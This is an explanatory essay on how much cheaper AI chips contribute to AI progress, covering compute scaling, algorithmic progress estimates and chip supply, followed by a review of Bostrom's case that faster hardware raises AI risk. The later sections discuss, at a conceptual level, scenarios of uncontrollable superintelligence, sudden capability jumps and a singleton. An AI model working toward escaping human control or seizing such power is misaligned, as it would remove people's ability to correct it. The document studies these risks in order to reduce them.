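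More compute helps here too, but the curve has a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve: it rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the same work, the researchers used over 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted this formula:

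**pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)**

Here *C* is the compute used, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 80 per cent and a *B* of 1, would solve 50 per cent of problems at *C*mid. Ten times that compute would take it to about 75 per cent, and another factor of ten would add only five percentage points.

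A developer near the ceiling therefore needs a better starting model or a better method. In the same experiments, a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model. So using more compute in the first phase of training can make the second phase more productive.

A trained model can also use more compute while it works on a problem. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter whether the question is easy or hard, so the model has to produce more tokens to use more compute on a hard question. Reasoning systems do this by writing out intermediate steps. A model can also make several attempts. If it solves a problem one time in ten and something can check the answers, it will succeed 65 per cent of the time with ten independent attempts and 88 per cent with twenty. Without a reliable check, the extra attempts help much less.

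Long reasoning takes more computation than the 2-FLOP rule suggests, because for each new token the model also processes the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula, in which the ratio of this extra computation to the basic amount is the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a width of 10,000, a text of 120,000 tokens doubles the computation per token. Newer designs can reduce the extra computation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a 2026 test in which the delay before the first token grew with the square of the text's length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

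Chess provides the longest record of how extra computation at run time affects performance. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. If each player has ten options, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Looking one move further therefore takes ten times as much computation, unless the program can skip unpromising lines.

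Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. The designers of Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had used a similar figure of 200 points when planning the machine. A chart published in 2018 by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows chess ratings rising in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially.

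How much the returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure them. A 242-point advantage means an expected score of about 80 per cent, or odds of four to one, and each further 242 points multiplies the odds by four again. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the odds of winning by four, which is less than proportional but not negligible.

Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess strength to computing power. That share is probably too high, because algorithms improved over the same years and a correlation can't fully separate the two effects. Their own paper cites a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level.

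### More experiments

The final training run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 12.3 per cent (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax). The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. The shares of actual FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

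Better chips let a laboratory run more of these experiments for the same money, and the experiments can show how to use compute more efficiently. Researchers trained more than 400 models to find Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text. On the corrected formula, a model with that balance would reach Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Larger experiments also matter because some methods, like the transformer in the comparison described earlier, show most of their advantage only at scale.

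A company may develop a stronger model with a smaller final training run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but that its total development, including experiments, probably took more. It cited projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025.

None of this shows how much faster algorithms improve when compute gets cheaper. Spending figures show that developers think experiments are worth buying, but doubling the number of experiments may not double the discoveries. Researchers still have to think of the ideas and interpret the results, and a long training run takes weeks even for a company that could afford several at once. Companies behind the frontier can also copy what others have learned. Denain and Wu suggest that this might explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies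 are too few to tell.

### More copies at work

Moravec pointed out in 1998 that robots have an advantage over animals because once one machine learns a skill, every other machine can copy it. He pictured large computers at a factory doing the training and many cheaper machines using the results. Today's developers work in much the same way, except that most of the copies run in data centres.

With more chips, a developer can run more copies of an AI model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 390,000 a year earlier. Across 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, whereas research got the larger share in 2024.

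Suppose half of that capacity, 870,000 H100s, runs the hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters at 10 per cent of the chips' peak speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for this kind of work. Each chip then produces about 250 tokens a second. If one copy writes 50 tokens a second, OpenAI could run roughly four million copies at once. The estimate changes in proportion to the assumed size and speed, so it could be off by a factor of several.

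Running more copies of an AI system gets more work done, though it doesn't make any single copy more intelligent. Extra copies help most with work that divides easily, such as answering separate customers, testing thousands of programs or making many attempts at the same proof, and less with work where each step depends on the one before.

Running copies of a model also takes chips that could be used for research, so a company that serves more customers has fewer left for experiments unless it can buy or rent more. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Cheaper computation eases the trade-off between serving customers and doing research. It also matters well beyond the leading companies, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

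### Which ideas win

Hardware also influences which kinds of AI people build. Neural networks are the main example. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker points out that researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field didn't widely accept deep neural networks (those with many layers) until decades later. Ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, so training deep networks was impractical. The available computers and programming languages were much better suited to symbolic AI, which applies hand-written rules to stored facts.

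GPUs were designed for graphics, but in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker compares two projects on recognising cats in images. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The best-known result of this change is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained it on 1.2 million labelled images in five to six days, using two graphics cards sold for computer games. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, which was one of the main limits on the network's size. The results got worse when the researchers shrank the network by removing any one of the five layers that detect visual patterns, even though each of those layers held no more than 1 per cent of the parameters. They expected faster graphics cards and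 more data to be enough to improve the results further.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a different conclusion from much the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods which can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers keep choosing knowledge-based methods because they give quick results, and the available compute looks roughly fixed over the few years a project lasts. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that can use more of it eventually overtake them.

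Sutton's examples include chess, where searching through millions of positions beat attempts to program human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

AlexNet fits both accounts. It learned its features from data instead of relying on ones experts had designed, as Sutton would expect, and its architecture happened to suit a chip made for games. But Sutton would say neural networks won because learning is a better method in the long run, while Hooker leaves open whether another approach would have done as well if engineers had built chips for it. She admits this is hard to test, because nobody can rerun the history of AI with different hardware. Sutton's examples have a similar weakness, since he chose them after the winners were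 known.

Specialised chips have probably made it harder for new AI methods to win the hardware lottery. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers had good reason to design for methods their customers already used. The rapid improvement in AI accelerators has therefore mainly benefited neural networks that rely on matrix arithmetic, and a rival approach would have to beat them without most of those gains.

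## How much of AI's recent progress comes from better chips?

Cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the recent growth in the compute used to train leading AI models, and higher spending accounts for the rest. When better algorithms and data are also counted, the chips' share of progress falls to between 10 and 20 per cent, though estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. These shares also don't show how much progress there would have been without better chips, because spending and algorithms partly depend on them.

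### Chips and money

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them grows about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the 49 per cent annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives almost the same figure as the growth in compute:

**3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2**

Growth factors multiply, so the usual way to divide growth among its causes is to compare their logarithms, which add up:

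**share of cheaper chips = log 1.49 / log 5.2 ≈ 24 per cent**

In other words, training compute doubles about 2.4 times a year, and cheaper chips supply a little over half of one doubling.

The compute trend starts in 2020, though, while the price-performance estimate starts only in 2023. The 90 per cent interval for compute growth is four- to sixfold a year. If price-performance improved at its slower long-run rate of 32 per cent a year, the chips' share would be 17 per cent. Epoch puts the total growth in frontier training compute since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Price-performance gains of 32 to 49 per cent a year would account for a factor of 5 to 10, leaving a factor of 1,000 to 2,000 for spending.

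Hardware used to matter more. Cheaper computers accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in AI researchers' computing power in the 1990s, according to a rough estimate based on figures from Moravec and AI Impacts.

That changed with deep learning. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one of the largest known training runs, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Training compute grew a billionfold in the 13 years between AlexNet and Grok 4, while performance per dollar, at the long-run rate, grew about 37-fold.

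### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch has also split the growth in a way that leaves prices out. It took 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each it collected whatever was known about the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip, and Epoch AI then fitted a trend to each:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (log scale) |
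|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the measured 4.2-fold, because some models lack one or more of the figures. Developers also seem to have got closer to their chips' peak speed, by about 10 per cent a year, but that trend rests on only 22 models. The number of chips has an even larger share, 48 per cent, among the five largest models at any time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems, likewise attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger systems, some of which now have more than 100,000 chips.

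Faster chips and cheaper chips both come out at about a quarter partly by coincidence, since speed per chip and speed per dollar can grow at quite different rates. The result also depends on the starting date. If the series begins in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows by 1.6 times a year, probably because the series then includes more of the switch to tensor cores.

Longer runs can't keep contributing for much longer. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but it has to start with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to:

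**effective compute ∝ *T* × e^(−*gT*)**

This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by 35 per cent a year and algorithms threefold, so *g* is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4, and the best run length is 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and the other two rates in the table stayed the same, training compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, and faster chips would account for about 40 per cent of the growth.

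### The world's supply of AI chips

Growth in the total supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In January 2026 the total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) from the news site The Decoder. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding server and building overheads. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of global capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

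Capacity has also become more concentrated in single sites. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held the record with 80,000 H100-equivalents. The current record holder, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be slower growth unless another site reaches that size first.

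The capacity that chip makers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Cheaper chips played almost no part in the surge of 2023, because performance per dollar was almost flat at the time. Instead, buyers spent far more after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia's revenue from computing chips and systems rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI.

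Since 2024, better chips have mattered more. If performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year while new capacity grew 2.5-fold, that improvement accounted for over two-fifths of the growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026 Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, increased its shipments of them by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000 chips. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, because the average chip was also about a fifth more powerful.

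Frontier training compute has therefore grown faster than the supply of chips, which is possible only while the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chip time. Eventually, training compute can grow no faster than total computing capacity, and better price-performance accounts for a larger share of growth in total capacity than of recent growth in training compute.

### Better algorithms and data

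The best-known early estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (often rounded to three), or 22,000 over the whole period.

Their method treated algorithmic quality as if it grew steadily with time and were the same for every developer. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and those with the best algorithms often have the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argues, in a critique discussed in an Epoch AI newsletter, that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

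Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different approach. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

**capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b***

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama series, because the models in a family share methods and data but differ in compute. On average, *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. One year's rise in *b* therefore improves capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

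The estimate depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The first family gives about fivefold progress a year, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. With statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate is still roughly consistent with the total rise in frontier capability, which was about 0.55 a year. Algorithms and data account for 0.30 of that, and fivefold growth in compute would supply another 0.27.

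Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both studies, writes in the newsletter that his best guess is tenfold progress a year across all phases of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He also points out that this is hard to believe, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would use compute a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design.

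Better data may explain part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods of building and training models and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest methods by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is not much more than the gain from data alone.

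Patel and Han warn that careful filtering of text may help small models more than large ones. They also left out data that developers generate with AI models or pay experts to produce, and leading companies use both widely. Their figure is therefore probably low for frontier models.

The table adds each estimate of algorithmic progress to the growth in spending (3.5-fold) and price-performance (1.49-fold), again on a logarithmic scale. Some rows don't sum to 100 because of rounding.

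| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Algorithms and data | Spending | Cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× a year (Patel and Han) | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| 3× a year (the 2024 estimate, rounded) | 40% | 46% | 15% |
| 6× a year (Ho and colleagues) | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| 10× a year (Anson Ho's best guess) | 58% | 32% | 10% |

Chips' share of the progress is fairly small on all of these estimates, so it varies less than might be expected. The estimates differ more on how much came from spending and how much from algorithms and data.

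In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give compute a much larger role than Ho and colleagues do. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They estimate that progress in methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

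Their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is close to the earlier ones. Compute comes out so far ahead of algorithms because of the two models they compare. They start with Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, although the more capable GPT-4 had come out four months earlier. They end with GPT-4.5 and estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two, in about a year and a half. At the usual fivefold a year, it would have grown about 13-fold.

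The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, about eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, and the rest of the analysis stayed the same, compute would still explain most of the improvement between the two models. Compute also remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with the most speculative figures. The study is good evidence that scale matters a great deal, but 80 to 90 per cent is probably too high for the frontier as a whole. The study also leaves out reasoning models and doesn't separate better chips from larger budgets.

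### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some of what these studies count as algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how each change affected the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave only a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate results would suggest 21.7-fold.

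They also ran the comparison described earlier, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Extrapolating to the scale typical of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), they got the following:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
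| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains to developers with more compute. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from the same decade of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years, so for very small developers, hardware may have improved faster than algorithms.

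This also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on what it is measured against. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year, but it stays twice as efficient as a slightly simpler transformer. Nobody has invented anything new, so the apparent progress against the LSTM comes entirely from the extra compute.

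On these figures, a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have got 37 per cent of the total algorithmic gain, measured in logarithms. If we credit the other 63 per cent to compute, and give cheaper chips their usual quarter of that credit, the chips' share of progress rises from 15 to about 21 per cent in the table's threefold row. This is only one way to divide the credit, because the gain depended on both the transformer and the compute.

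The extrapolation is also long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in the table. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments show fairly clearly that the transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is much less certain.

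### Would the spending have happened without better chips?

Buyers may spend more because computation is cheaper, which the simple split ignores. Suppose that when a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, buyers purchase 1.49^*ε* times as much. If *ε* is 1, spending doesn't change and cheaper chips account for a quarter of the growth in training compute, as in the simple split. If *ε* is 2, buyers purchase 2.2 times as much and cheaper chips account for nearly half of the growth. For cheaper chips to account for all of it, *ε* would have to be about 4.

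The events of 2023 are evidence against such a strong response, at least in the short run. Spending on AI chips more than tripled that year while performance per dollar hardly changed, so something else must have raised demand, most likely the success of ChatGPT. Falling prices can't explain the demand behind the 2026 shortage either.

Over a longer period, AI progress depends much more on better chips. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million. If performance per dollar had not improved since AlexNet, it would have cost about 37 times as much, or $26 billion. It is hard to see who would have paid that for a single model. Without the cheaper models that came before it, investors would also have had much less evidence that it was worth building. Better chips supplied only a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic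 scale, but the largest training runs would probably not have happened without them.

Some progress that seems to come from better data also depends on compute used outside the final training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with about 3 per cent of the training compute BERT used, but it required training BERT first. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training the larger model and of using it to generate text for training later models.

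### The case for money and software

Better chips also depended on better algorithms, because chips were of limited use to AI until researchers had methods that could exploit them. Patel and Han think better model designs contributed mainly by making large training runs possible, since they prevent failures that occur when developers add more parameters or use more chips. Their efficiency figures leave out most of this contribution. So if better chips deserve extra credit for enabling gains from new algorithms, better algorithms deserve extra credit too.

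Recent progress also fits a software explanation quite well. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth as much as ten times more compute in the first phase of training. There was no comparable jump in chip performance at the time, although part of the improvement came from using more inference compute.

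Rising spending has been the largest source of growth in training compute, but it is also the most likely to slow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. These companies can borrow to keep spending, but they can't keep multiplying their budgets by 3.5 every year. If spending on training grew by only 50 per cent a year and chips kept improving at 49 per cent, training compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, and half of that growth would come from better chips.

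## Why single out hardware as risky to speed up?

Bostrom made the best-known case against faster hardware in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one chapter, he concludes that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in computer chips, at least if future generations count as much as people alive now. Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarised his reasoning in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), part of an online reading group on the book.

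In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik also puts hardware among the technologies that are "probably bad to accelerate". He takes his reasons from Bostrom, so his essay adds little independent support. But his main aim is to prevent suffering rather than extinction, which suggests that people with quite different values could accept the argument.

### The five grounds

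Bostrom describes four ways in which faster chips could make AI more dangerous, and gives one reason to expect little benefit in return. Each ground depends on further assumptions:

| Ground | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI arrives sooner | Lack of computing power is holding AI back, and people would use extra time to make it safer |
| Developers need less understanding to build it | Extra computation can replace insight, and the resulting systems are harder to control |
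| A larger hardware overhang makes the jump in capability more sudden | Software is holding AI back while computing power builds up |
| More groups can build it | Computation is a large part of what keeps them out, and the newcomers are less careful |
| Still faster chips bring few other benefits | Existing chips are good enough for most of the other uses that help society |

All four arguments depend on the assumptions that very capable AI is hard to control and that people can prepare for it. If it were easy to control, most of the case against cheap chips would disappear. Apart from these assumptions, the argument about time is fairly independent of the arguments about understanding and access, because a developer that understood its system well and had no rivals might still need more years to make it safe.

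The arguments about understanding and access partly overlap, because both depend on developers being able to make up for a lack of skill with more computation. The access argument also applies to groups that have the skill but not the money, because cheap chips help them too.

The arguments about time and overhang are strongest in different situations. Suppose AI depends on an algorithm that someone will discover in 2040 however fast chips are. Faster chips would then leave a larger overhang in 2040 but wouldn't bring AI any sooner. If the algorithm already exists and computers are too slow to run it, faster chips do bring AI sooner, but the first system will need nearly all the computing power its developer can afford, which leaves little overhang. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so faster chips could have some of both effects, but counting both at full strength overestimates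 the danger.

Bostrom saw one possible benefit in a sudden jump. If a single project went from human-level AI to something far more capable within days, its rivals would have no time to catch up. The result might be what he calls a singleton, a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. A singleton could end wars and technology races, which separate countries find hard to do. But a sudden jump would also leave people less time to respond, and nobody could restrain a singleton with bad aims. Bostrom thought faster hardware was undesirable on balance.

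### State risks and step risks

The argument from less time depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. Bostrom compares it to the risk a soldier takes by keeping his head above the parapet, where a sniper is more likely to hit him the longer he stays. Asteroids are a state risk for humanity, and so is nuclear war for as long as rival countries have nuclear weapons.

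A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "transition risk", according to Damon Binder's 2021 analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

Bostrom treated the creation of superintelligence mainly as a step risk, at least if the takeoff is fast. The risk then depends on how well people have prepared, and he gave two reasons to expect preparation to improve with time. Researchers had only recently begun to work on the control problem, the problem of making sure that an AI much more capable than people does what they intend. Society might also become more peaceful, better informed and better at international cooperation. He thought the state risk was low by comparison, because an existential catastrophe (human extinction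 or something equally permanent) was very unlikely within any one decade with the technology of the time.

Bostrom also considers an argument for developing superintelligence quickly. A safe superintelligence would reduce the risks from other technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence came first, humanity would therefore face only its risks instead of the risks of both. This could favour speed even if superintelligence were the most dangerous technology. But the argument assumes that the danger from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives, and he expects that danger to fall over several decades.

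If every kind of thinking and work sped up equally, AI would arrive earlier but people would be just as well prepared for it. Bostrom is fairly favourable towards improving human intelligence for a similar reason, since cleverer people would make faster progress on controlling AI as well as on building it. But faster chips speed up AI development much more than they speed up lawmaking, diplomacy or human thought. They do help safety researchers who run experiments on AI models work faster, which makes up for some of the lost time.

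### How much difference does a delay make?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quantified this trade-off in *Differential Technological Development*. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points. Open Philanthropy assumed that safe AI would end all the other risks, and spread their 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. On these assumptions, each year of delay adds about 0.165 points of state risk.

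If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, each year of delay would reduce step risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points. This is less than the risk that each year of delay adds. On these figures, getting AI sooner would make humanity slightly safer.

The answer changes if AI is more dangerous. The next table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and halves every 20 years, while the other risks stay at 0.165 per cent a year:

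| Delay | Risk from AI when it arrives | Other risks during the delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 years | 14.1% | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| 20 years | 10% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 40 years | 5% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 80 years | 1.3% | 12.4% | 13.5% |

(The total is slightly less than the sum, because humanity can only go extinct once.)

In this example, the best delay is about 43 years. Under Binder's general rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe transition is greater than the yearly risk from everything else. If the other risks in this example were above roughly 0.9 per cent a year, it would be best not to wait at all.

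None of these inputs is well established. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and it pointed out that other technological risks won't be spread evenly over the century. Some might arrive only after AI, in which case speeding up AI wouldn't reduce the time spent exposed to them. But the example shows that people who disagree about speeding up AI are likely to differ on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else and how quickly preparation makes it safer.

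Faster chip progress would also bring AI forward only modestly. If cheaper chips account for about 15 per cent of AI progress, as in one of the estimates given earlier, then doubling their rate of improvement speeds up AI progress by about 15 per cent. AI that was ten years away would arrive in 8.7 years. If AI would carry a 20 per cent risk on the original schedule, and the other assumptions in the table hold, losing those 1.3 years raises the total risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Because the risk is of killing eight billion people, even this small increase amounts to 60 million expected deaths. The effect could be larger, since cheaper chips may attract more spending and allow more experiments.

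An extra year for safety research may be worth less if it comes early. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects this research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then study the system directly and use it in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress before the work slows down. Slower hardware progress would mostly lengthen the period before such a system exists, when researchers have only weaker ones to study. This weakens the argument that faster hardware is risky because it leaves less time for safety research, though today's systems may resemble later ones closely enough for early work to be useful.

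### The Great Filter and unforeseen benefits

Grace reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. One is that Bostrom may have greatly underestimated the state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that spread through space. So between the formation of a star and the spread of a civilisation through space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies in our future, something destroys nearly every civilisation at about our stage or later.

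Amodei argues that the filter is probably not the kind of AI Bostrom fears. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been, and nobody has seen either. Some ways of reasoning about our own position in the universe also suggest that the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us. If so, people should worry less about AI and more about other dangers, especially those that would come before AI. In the worked example, this raises the yearly risk and shortens the best delay.

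This is weak support for faster chips. Members of the reading group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space. They also said that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop almost everyone, which suggests the filter is behind us. And if building AI quickly were a reliable way past the filter, some earlier civilisation should have done it, and people should be able to see the results.

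Amodei also objects to Bostrom's view of the benefits of better hardware. Bostrom accepts that computers have done a lot of good. For example, they made the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI find each other and develop their ideas. But he thinks existing hardware is already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replies that people could have said the same about machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s and would have been wrong. When a trend has kept producing benefits that nobody predicted, being unable to see further ones is poor evidence that there are none left.

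Her objection has some merit, since few people in 2014 would have named conversation with a language model as a use that cheaper chips would make affordable. But that benefit comes from AI, the same technology that may be dangerous, so it doesn't show that faster chips do much good apart from AI. The objection makes it less certain that the benefits are small, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the dangers.

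### Could faster growth lower the risk?

Some economists and philosophers question whether slower technological progress is safer. Tomasik relays a point from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, that rising incomes tend to accompany democracy, peace and more tolerant values. Faster growth could also bring more trade between rival countries, and people may find it easier to cooperate when everyone is getting richer.

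Tomasik answers that what matters is how wise society is at a given level of technology, not on a given date. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were soon close to building general AI. Their institutions would have improved too, but probably not as much as they did over the centuries that actually passed. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because a slow-growing world might fall into another cold war, and an arms race could speed up AI even while the economy stagnated.

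Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* presents the case for growth as an economic model. In his account, humanity is living through a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technology but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but can improve the chance of long-run survival by getting humanity through this period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed the idea in a paper with the same title.

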